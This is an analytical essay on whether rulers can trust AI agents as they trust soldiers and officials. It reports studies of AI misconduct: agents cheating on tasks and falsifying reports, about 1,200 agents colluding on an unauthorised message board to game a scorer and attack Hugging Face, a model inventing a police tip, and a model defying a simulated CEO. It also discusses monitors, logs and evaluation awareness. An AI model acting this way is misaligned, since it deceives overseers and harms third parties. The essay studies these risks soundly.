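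Foreign guards have also protected modern autocrats. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard restored Ahmed Abdallah to power in the Comoros, a small state in the Indian Ocean, and his men then became officers in Abdallah's presidential guard. They had no clan or party on the islands and depended on the president for their position. But South Africa's government helped pay for the guard, so Abdallah was not its only patron. In November 1989, when the guard's future was in doubt, someone shot Abdallah dead in his palace while Denard was present. A French court later acquitted Denard of the murder, but the guard had failed to protect the president, and the mercenaries controlled the country until French troops arrived in December.

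Turan Shah and Osman both died because soldiers expected to lose their positions. In each case an earlier ruler had made the soldiers strong, and a later one tried to change the arrangement once the state depended on them. The soldiers' good service in the early years was little evidence of how they would act once they were strong, because a small new regiment has no realistic chance of taking over the state.

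A ruler's trials of AI would have the same weakness. If ten AI agents in a tax office obey every order, the ruler learns how they behave when they cannot seize power and he can easily switch them off. He learns much less about how a system would behave once it also runs the police and the army and has replaced the people who did that work. After his death, the system might also follow his old instructions, or those of the company that supplied it, instead of obeying his heir.

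AI agents differ from Mamluks and Janissaries in their motives and in how fast they could change. Mamluks wanted land, rank and safety from demotion, and years in barracks together taught them to trust each other. An AI model doesn't gradually acquire a family or a business. Its training might still give it goals that conflict with being replaced, but a ruler cannot infer from the Mamluks how likely that is. An update can also alter every copy of a model overnight, much faster than the Janissaries changed. If AI agents help to train their successors, the ruler could also lose control of recruitment, as happened in Egypt once Mamluks were buying and training the next generation.

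### A machine to retaliate for dead leaders

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Its sensors monitored signs of a nuclear strike, including radioactivity, heat and shocks in the ground (Smith, 2009, *The Dead Hand*).

Perimeter may have been meant partly to restrain the leaders themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, explain that a leader who sees an unclear warning of an attack may launch at once, for fear that he will soon be unable to. If retaliation is certain anyway, he can wait to find out whether the warning is false.

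Accounts conflict on how much Perimeter could do without people. The American arms expert Bruce Blair revealed the system in 1993, and it was long thought that an officer in a deep bunker had to approve the launch. According to Smith, declassified interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility that it was fully automatic. In the same interviews, officials expressed doubts about its reliability, and some questioned whether it was ever fully deployed. Others hold that the designers considered the sensors needed for autonomous operation but never included them.

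If the leadership did keep an officer in the chain, it was most likely because launching on a false alarm would have been catastrophic and irreversible. An officer could notice that something was wrong with the readings. But he could also refuse to fire after a real attack, since his country would already be in ruins and retaliation would save nobody. If so, Soviet leaders accepted a real chance of disobedience to reduce the chance of a mistaken launch.

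A ruler might make a similar choice with AI by letting it watch, plan and recommend while people take the few irreversible steps. If Perimeter was instead fully automatic, it is a strong counterexample to the restraint argument, because leaders would have trusted a machine of doubtful reliability with the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

In either version, Perimeter is poor evidence about defection. It had a single task and was designed to act when the leaders were dead, so they had no reason to fear that it would overthrow them. An AI agent that commanded the police would have many tasks and could betray a ruler who was still alive.

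### A computer network that officials did not want

According to the New East Digital Archive, 3 million officials were trying to track the Soviet planned economy by 1960. Forecasters expected that meeting growth targets would require a bureaucracy as large as the working population within 20 years.

Computers looked like a solution. The military researcher Anatoly Kitov proposed a national network in the late 1950s, according to Santos Junior's *A Internyet comunista* (2024). From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, promoted a more ambitious plan called OGAS, which would have linked computers across the country to manage the economy. The project did not get the funding it needed in 1970, according to the P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

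The plan faced several obstacles. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR tried to create its internet in the 1960s* reports that the authorities thought it cost too much and did not believe Glushkov's promise that it would pay for itself within a few years. Officials also complained that a unified system ignored their departments' particular interests. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* says more bluntly that a network would have alarmed senior officials who wanted to hide their inefficient departments from oversight. It calls the bureaucracy Glushkov's worst enemy but also points to the lack of reliable data.

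OGAS might have failed even without obstruction from self-interested officials. It was expensive and unproven, and even a perfect network would have processed the false figures that factories and ministries fed into it. But the leadership was also asking for cooperation from the people whom the network would have exposed. These officials controlled the data and had a say in the plan, so they could obstruct it without openly defying anyone. The leadership became interested again in the late 1960s, when the United States was developing ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but OGAS still did not get the money.

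Officials could obstruct AI agents in the same way, by withholding records or insisting that their department is a special case. But a ruler today has some advantages over the Soviet leadership. He can use AI in one tax office without first building a national network, and AI agents can read ordinary documents that a 1960s computer could not have used. The agents may also find some of the false figures by comparing one department's records with another's.

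But the Soviet authorities did let Glushkov apply his ideas within particular industries. A ministry could use computers for its own work without Moscow learning more about what the ministry was doing. Officials may welcome AI agents that draft their reports and resist any that check them. AI could then spread quickly through a government without making its officials much easier to control.

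## How reliable are AI agents by a ruler's standards?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies published a great deal about how AI agents misbehave. They mostly studied agents that write software or attack test networks, and few considered how a ruler might use them. A ruler would want to know whether an agent carries out orders that a decent official might refuse, whether it does its work or only seems to, whether it stays within its instructions and, above all, whether it would stand by him in a crisis. There is fairly good evidence on improper orders but almost none on loyalty in a crisis.

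### Orders to cheat

The best direct comparison of human and AI agents is a dice experiment in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

In the main comparison, 390 people acted as principals. Each wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human agent and an AI agent to report the rolls for them, and stated which results they expected the agent to report. Another 975 people were the human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the principal wanted. The AI agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released by the end of 2024.

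Human and AI agents both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the principal wanted as much cheating as possible, human agents fully complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, without telling them, so it was not caused by people writing more bluntly to machines.

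They then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. The table shows what the agents did under each kind of instruction. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| What the principal wanted | Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
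| Honesty | Human | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| | AI | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Some cheating | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| | AI | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| | AI | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When the principal wanted to declare nothing, human and AI agents were equally likely to stay completely honest. Of the rest, most humans complied only partly, while nearly all AI agents did exactly what the principal wanted. A ruler would see partial compliance as a form of shirking. If a policeman is ordered to arrest fifty people and brings in twenty, he has not openly refused, and it may be hard to prove that he could have found more.

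AI agents had no such advantage when the principal wanted only some cheating, and in the tax game they complied less often than people did. These instructions tend to be ambiguous, which makes the results noisy, but rulers also give ambiguous orders.

Small differences in compliance matter more when an order has to pass through several steps. If three people must each carry out an improper order, and each complies 42% of the time, the order gets through about 7% of the time. With three AI agents that each comply 93% of the time, it gets through about 80% of the time. Amodei's warning that AI would remove a limit on repression depends on a gap like this one.

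The gap is probably much smaller in a real autocracy, where an official who refuses may lose his job or his freedom. The human agents in the experiments were Americans who gave up only a small bonus if they refused. The games also involved no social interaction, so they can't show what happens when agents talk to each other.

The ruler also faces the problem that somebody else may be instructing the agent. In the tax game, the AI agents helped their principals cheat the tax collector, who is in the ruler's position. A provincial governor could use an obedient AI agent to understate the harvest more cheaply and with fewer witnesses than with a human clerk. In a supplementary experiment, principals chose agents by looking at the agents' past reports. They preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

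Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheated more when they controlled the machine indirectly. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% were honest when they could set a dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" and leave the details to a simple program. Officials who would hesitate to falsify a report may therefore be willing to give an AI agent a target and not ask how the agent met it.

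The researchers tried to reduce compliance by adding warnings to the agents' instructions. General reminders about honesty had little effect on the three newer models in the dice game. Honesty became their most common response only when the principal's own message ended with a flat ban on misreporting. This suggests that a ruler could limit some abuses by his officials, but only with a specific rule for each abuse and control over the messages his officials send.

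### Orders to repress

The models' makers had not prepared them for a minor offence like misreporting dice, but have put far more effort into preventing serious abuses. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. The requests included building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation and finding a company's critics in its user data.

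Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with about half, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a system for identifying protest organisers, while DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished citizens for joining unauthorised protests.

Direct requests were the easiest of six difficulty levels. The models generally resisted less at the harder levels, and all five complied almost every time at the hardest. Hall concludes that the models cannot yet judge the systems they contribute to, even when their makers' published rules require it. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked those scores against human raters, so the exact percentages could change, though the large differences between models on direct requests probably would not.

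An autocrat would consider the two models that refused every direct request unreliable, but he can at least plan around them, just as he can avoid asking a judge known for honesty. A model that refuses half the time, or only once it understands what it is part of, is worse for him because it may refuse in the middle of an operation.

Elected governments dislike such refusals too. Hall recounts a dispute in which Anthropic drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hall also describes a similar argument, that elected governments and courts should decide which uses of AI are acceptable, rather than private companies. An autocrat would also object to a company making that decision, though he would lack an electoral mandate.

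A state can get around a foreign company's refusals by training its own model, or by further training an open-weight model, which its makers have published for anyone to run. Hall's tests measure only what an ordinary user can get from a model, and Hall notes that someone able to change the model could gain tremendous power without it showing in such a test. Refusals are therefore a serious obstacle for a ruler who rents AI from abroad, but a much smaller one for a ruler with capable engineers.

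### Cheating on ordinary work

A model that accepts every order may still do the work badly and hide it. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

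| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so generalizing about the reliability of "AI agents" makes little sense. The best score, 0.8%, may also depend on very few cases. If Gray Swan ran one variant of each of the 25 scenarios five times, there were 125 runs, and 0.8% of 125 is a single run. Gray Swan may well have used more variants, but a ruler should not put much weight on the difference between 0.8% and, say, 2%.

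A ruler might have to choose between a model that cheats less and one that refuses fewer of his orders. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models refused all of Hall's direct requests. Open-weight models, which a state could adapt most easily, were among those that cheated most, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). This is only a rough pattern. One version of Google's Gemini resisted most of Hall's direct requests, but another had the worst cheating score, and the two tests used different versions of every company's models.

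An earlier study by UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, found a narrower range. The institute counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests. They ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

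The models did not always admit to cheating when the institute's researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case either. Recent case studies by Anthropic describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The prefecture in Pan and Chen's study misled the province mostly by leaving things out, and the agent that deleted the shared file did much the same.

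AI agents leave more evidence of what they did than officials do. The prefecture's omissions became known only through a leak, whereas a company can usually keep a full transcript of its agents' actions. A ruler would still need people or machines he trusts to read the transcripts.

#### Does petty cheating predict worse?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that a cheating model will behave worse when more is at stake. An August 2026 Anthropic study described by InternetUA offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misalignment.

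Cheating is much less closely tied to disloyalty in human officials than in AI agents. Asad's regime let security officials profit from smuggling because it helped to keep them loyal, and a corrupt general may support a ruler because an honest successor would put him on trial. An AI agent that fakes its results gains no such stake in the ruler's survival. Rulers used to tolerating theft to keep officials loyal might therefore be mistaken to tolerate cheating by AI agents.

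### The Hugging Face break-in

Officials who cheat alone cost a ruler money, but they can threaten him if they organise. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents began to work together while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the findings under the same title.

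The agents were running in separate closed environments. After deciding that it could not solve its task legitimately, one agent set up a message board without permission on 8 July. More than 50 others posted there within a few hours, and they soon found a general way to cheat on the test. During the week of 7–13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other.

After finding a way to cheat, the agents spent days trying to make their results look legitimate, because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack, most often because they hoped to learn more about the scorer.

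In more than 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agents also put a deliberate falsehood in the record of what they had done, though the cases the investigators saw were tests that a reader could easily notice. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people; they were trying to get past the automatic scorer.

The agents' motive was closer to routine failure than to defection, but that would not reassure a ruler much. They were trying to get good marks, as provincial officials do when they inflate harvest figures, and the investigators do not describe any attempt to seize control of OpenAI. But their conduct was comparable to several hundred officials setting up a secret postal service and breaking into another country's statistics office to make their harvest figures look right.

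A ruler might worry even more that the agents apparently warned no one. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website that draws on METR's data, agents asked themselves in at least twenty transcripts whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

Human conspiracies rarely get so large without an informer, and Quinlivan's account of coup-proofing relies on this. If each of 20 plotters has a 5% chance of informing, the plot stays secret about 36% of the time, and with 700 plotters it practically never does. For 700 plotters to have at least a 50% chance of keeping the secret, each one's chance of informing must be at most about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the plotters decide independently, which copies of the same model may not do. The comparison also favors human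 informers, because rulers pay them, while nobody had offered these agents anything for reporting the others.

The incident is weaker evidence about the AI agents that a ruler could buy, because most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and its agreement with the investigators excluded the questions of how well its safeguards had worked and how far the break-in had gone. The investigators also studied only one week, but by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July.

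### Actions nobody asked for

AI agents can also exceed their instructions without any plan or accomplices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes such cases on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude ran commands on outside servers, got around restrictions on paywalled data, and submitted a sensitive form.

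Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the police a tip claiming that it had seen "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

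The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact, and it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The same behaviour could do much more harm in a police state. An AI informer that invents a sighting because its task seems to call for one would add to the false accusations that make purges so large in Gregory and colleagues' model, and the secret police might not treat its tips as spam. Human informers also invent things, usually for money or out of spite, and experienced handlers learn to look for those motives, but Claude seems to have had neither.

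It is hard to say how often AI agents go beyond their instructions. Anthropic's published figures from three searches give very different rates.

| Where Anthropic's models overstepped | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
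| A broad search of many kinds of transcript | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It counts runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that come with released models.

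The other two rows come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and count cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The fourth case turned up in August among transcripts that the first search had missed. The broad search then found nothing else as serious, but most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents could hardly have broken into anything. Counting only the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for closer review, the rate is about one case per 2.3 million transcripts.

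In those four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Claude was no more disobedient than a soldier who fires live rounds because his officer told him they were blanks. A ruler who plans to use AI agents should worry about this kind of accident as well as misalignment, since governments often give their agents wrong information.

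### Safe because it is weak?

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether AI agents could cause one. It concludes that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. The previous rating was "very low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

In the report, Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately flawed training, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

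Each of the four reasons alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify a stronger conclusion if they do not share a flaw. A model that behaved well only when its makers were watching might undermine several of them at once, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR based the review solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

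If METR is right, the low rating shouldn't reassure a ruler much. He wants AI agents capable enough to replace officers and ministers, and greater capability would remove the main reason for thinking them safe. Similarly, Egorov and Sonin's dull vizier was loyal because he could not tell when a plot would succeed. A ruler can choose a dull vizier and keep him, but AI models improve every few months, and a ruler who refuses the newest one may fall behind his rivals.

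### Rates that do not convert

These figures can't be compared directly with the human ones. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and China punished about 1% of its party members in 2025, but the first is a rate per task and the second is a rate per person per year. An agent that did one such task on each of 250 working days, with a 0.8% chance of cheating each time, would have an 87% chance of cheating at least once. That is far above 1%, but the agent probably isn't far worse than a Chinese cadre, because the Chinese figure counts only people whom inspectors caught and punished.

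The settings differ as well. Gray Swan built its scenarios to give agents opportunities to cheat, and most real work may offer fewer. The table shows how many times an agent handling 10,000 tax cases a year would cheat at the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's test, depending on how many cases offer as much opportunity to cheat as the test did.

| Share of cases that tempt the agent | Best model (0.8%) | Worst model (62.8%) |
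|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 6,280 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 63 |

Nobody has measured the share for real government work, yet it matters as much as the choice of model. The damage from each case matters too. A governor who steals once may take 15 million, while an AI agent that skips a check in 80 cases may do almost no damage or let 80 large firms escape tax.

Köbis and colleagues avoided these difficulties by giving people and machines the same task. Gray Swan's published rates include no human baseline, so we do not know how many civil servants would have deleted the other team's file. A ruler could compare his clerks with an AI agent fairly easily by giving both the same hundred files, with a few traps among them. He would learn about routine failures in that office, but little about how either would behave in a crisis.

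The nearest thing to a test of loyalty is an Anthropic experiment, reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), in which the company was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and a simulated version of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, looked at the evidence and told Claude to stop. Claude continued anyway and helped an employee blow the whistle.

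A ruler would call that defection, because Claude put a principle above the head of the organisation that had made it and sided with a subordinate. But the researchers designed the scenario to produce a conflict, and a single result like this doesn't show how often a model would do the same elsewhere. The lead researcher nonetheless said the findings expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

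Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to pass the tests.

None of these tests covers a crisis in which the agent must work out who the ruler is. In a coup, several people may claim to be in charge, each holding some of the right passwords and controlling some of the ministries. Romania's soldiers in 1989 had to decide whether Ceauşescu was still in power, and they decided partly by watching each other. An AI agent instructed to obey the head of state would have to identify that person, perhaps within minutes and while receiving false messages from all sides. Even an agent that followed this instruction as faithfully as it could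 might mistake a general who had just captured the palace for the head of state, and obey him.

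## Can a ruler discipline an AI agent as officials are disciplined?

Rulers try to make sure that an official who is tempted to steal or change sides has more to lose than to gain, rather than relying on the official's good character. Each of the usual methods works better against some failures than others, and each has drawbacks.

| Means | What it mainly prevents | What it costs the ruler |
|---|---|---|
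| Fear of punishment | Open disobedience, careless theft | Officials hide bad news |
| Pay and privileges | Defection, because the post is worth keeping | Money, even in years when nobody would have betrayed him |
| Promotion | Shirking | Officials chase whatever the ruler measures |
| Compromising information | Defection by officials with something to hide | He has to leave their crimes unpunished |
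| Threats to family | Defection, flight abroad | Lasting hatred |
| Mutual suspicion | Conspiracy | Officials who need to cooperate avoid each other |

The threat of punishment deters officials least when the regime is close to falling, because they expect to escape it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer values his post at 6 and a successful coup at 20. If the coup has an even chance and he would lose only his post if it failed, joining is worth 10 to him on average, so he joins. A further punishment for failure keeps him loyal if he considers it worse than a loss of 8. But if the regime is crumbling and the coup has a 90% chance, the punishment has to be 15 times as bad, because he will probably never suffer it. Ceauşescu's soldiers were in roughly this position in the last days of his regime in December 1989. Blackmail has the same weakness, because compromising information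 is of little use once the man who holds it has fallen.

### The case that AI is harder to hold

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is an even worse problem for dictators than for democracies. In GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, a 2024 interview, he calls fear the most effective tool of every dictator in history and asks, "How do you terrorize an AI?" Stalin could send an official to the Gulag or kill his family, but neither threat would work on an algorithm. Harari adds in Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. In his view, a dictator who adopts AI is taking on another such subordinate.

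*Algorithmic A-Legality* makes a similar argument from legal philosophy, likening the application of law to autonomous AI to reading a criminal statute to a horse. Laws guide behaviour by threatening sanctions, and authoritarian states are especially practised at this. But an AI agent cannot meaningfully stand trial or go to prison, and it can quickly relocate, change or multiply.

The article also argues that strong states depend on loyalty, sacrifice, honour and commitment to the nation or the party, and that an AI agent can only simulate these. On this view, "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in human terms.

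A ruler might not care whether loyalty is real. Plenty of officials only pretend to be loyal, and he can work with them as long as they keep pretending. Real loyalty matters more in a crisis, when rewards and threats have lost their force. The freed Mamluk slaves who refused to leave their defeated master had nothing obvious to gain by staying. A ruler can hope that some of his officers are as devoted to him, but he has no comparable reason to expect devotion from a model. However, real devotion is scarce, which is why rulers spend so much on guards, informers and pay.

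There is a little experimental evidence on whether threats work on AI. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested ideas from criminology on AI models. Among the three models that cheated, threatening to shut the model down made no difference; the cheating rate was 67% with the threat and 68% without it. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%. A "guardian" cue, named after the criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages an offence, reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on the other two, DeepSeek and Qwen.

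These results are exploratory, since the researchers designed most of the analyses after seeing their main results. But they support Harari on threats, and suggest that a ruler who berates his AI agents as he berates his ministers may get more cheating, much as frightened officials produce more false reports.

*Governing AI Agents* warns that engineering AI agents to have something to lose could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else, as human agents do. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. To make his AI agents easier to punish, the ruler would have to give them some of the motives that make officials dangerous.

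#### Taking the constitution at its word

Harari also argues that a chatbot may treat a constitution's promises as true. Russia's constitution, for example, guarantees freedom of speech and prohibits censorship. Russian officials have learned, from their own experience and from what happened to others, not to act on these guarantees. A chatbot trained on the constitution has no fear of punishment, so it might tell a citizen that the police broke the law by arresting her for a poster.

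An embarrassing answer is a routine failure, but the same habit could lead an AI agent to defect. Suppose the constitution limits the president to two terms and he stays for a third. His generals understand that the limit was for show, but an AI agent instructed to obey the lawful head of state might conclude that he no longer holds that office.

The ruler can have the agent trained to ignore such clauses. The Chinese model DeepSeek complied at a high rate in Hall's tests, which suggests that makers can produce a much more compliant model. But someone has to tell the trainers which of the state's promises are false, and autocracies usually prefer not to put that in writing. The trainers also have to think of every clause that might matter, whereas a frightened official can work out for himself what to do in a new case.

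#### The ruler as a puppet

In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an autocrat who gives AI systems too much power "might become their puppet". An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a highly centralised state, it would only have to manipulate one paranoid person, as concubines, eunuchs and advisers have done for centuries. If the ruler's only news of his generals came from an AI agent, the agent could bring down any of them by reporting a plot.

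This argument assumes that the AI has some aim that manipulating the ruler would serve, though that aim need not be power. A system whose trainers rewarded it for winning the ruler's approval might learn to confirm his suspicions, and he could purge innocent generals without anyone having intended it. Courtiers also confirm a ruler's suspicions, but they have rivals who may contradict them, so the danger is greatest if the ruler gets all his information through one model.

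Harari advises rulers like Putin and Maduro not to rush to embrace AI, but he does not seem confident that they will listen. In the Spotmedia interview he says he fears new surveillance empires managed by millions of AIs. At its height, Ceauşescu's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers and still could not watch everyone all the time. Harari says a future Ceauşescu could do so with cameras, phones and AI.

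### Does a ruler need to frighten his agents?

Punishment works only by appealing to motives, so an AI agent that cannot be frightened may also be harder to tempt. Turan Shah's officers killed him to keep their positions, and Asad's brother hoped to succeed him. An AI agent has no career or family to protect, and a foreign government cannot bribe it with a villa. *Governing AI Agents* notes that human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, whereas the problem with AI agents is often that they do unfamiliar tasks badly. Threats would not make them more competent, even if they could be frightened.

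An AI agent can be unsafe even if it has fewer motives than an official. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so even though they had no careers or families.

Ruling without relying on fear could also give the ruler better information. Officials hide failures because they expect to be punished, as Soviet census-takers were in 1937. An AI agent can report a bad harvest without fearing punishment. But whether it does depends on its training, and an agent rewarded for good harvests may learn to report bad ones as good.

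Replacing a flawed model also avoids some of the dangers of a purge. A deleted model has no relatives in the army who might retaliate, and it leaves no colleagues afraid that they will be next. Engineers can correct every copy of a model directly, while a ruler who executes one general can't be sure how the others will respond.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will escape the control of authoritarian regimes while leaving them with more redundant and disaffected citizens. Some of these citizens would be officials whom the AI had replaced. They would know how the state works, and in the early years some of them would still have armed allies.

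### Correction instead of punishment

With AI agents, a ruler's main means of control are technical.

| Means | What it mainly prevents | What it costs the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Faults that show up in staged situations | Time, and it misses whatever nobody thought to stage |
| Logging | Undetected theft, shirking and false reporting | Trusted readers, and a record of his own orders |
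| Retraining | Repetition of a known fault | Possible new faults, and dependence on the trainers |
| Restoring an earlier version | Faults that an update introduced | The improvements that came with the update |
| Withdrawal | Further failures of any kind by that model | The work stops unless someone else can do it |

Most of these are better than what a ruler can do with people. He cannot restore a governor to how he was before a businessman influenced him. *Governing AI Agents* points out that developers can also read an agent's intermediate reasoning, though this may not reflect how the agent reached a decision. In the province from the tax example, a complete log might have exposed the missing 15 million within days.

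Monitoring only identifies problems, however, and someone has to act on them. If other AI agents read the logs, they may have the same faults as the agents they watch. Logs also contain compromising information about the ruler. An official who receives an illegal order by word of mouth has little evidence of it later. If the ruler gives the order to an AI agent, whoever controls the log can prove what he said and could use it to blackmail or prosecute him.

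A ruler can still use fear on the people who test, train and maintain the agents, since they, unlike the agents, have families and careers. This is probably the best answer to Harari's question. Stalin, for example, could have sent a model's engineers to the Gulag. The ruler would have far fewer engineers to watch than there are officers in an army, and could set two teams to check each other's work.

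Punishing engineers for a model's failures would bring back the old problems of disciplining officials through fear. An engineer who expects prison if the model fails a test has a strong reason to make sure it passes, perhaps by choosing easier tests. The ruler would then rely on frightened people for reports on machines that don't share their fear, and he would probably understand those machines less well than he understands a harvest. Each engineer would also be more dangerous than a typical officer, because an engineer who changes sides may be able to turn every copy of the model against the ruler.

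### Does good behaviour under test continue in use?

Testing an agent is useful only if it behaves the same way afterwards. Many recent models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The British government's testers warn in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that if a model recognises a test and acts on it, the results may not show how it will behave in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

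A model may recognize that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges this limit in its measurements, which count only the model's explicit statements.

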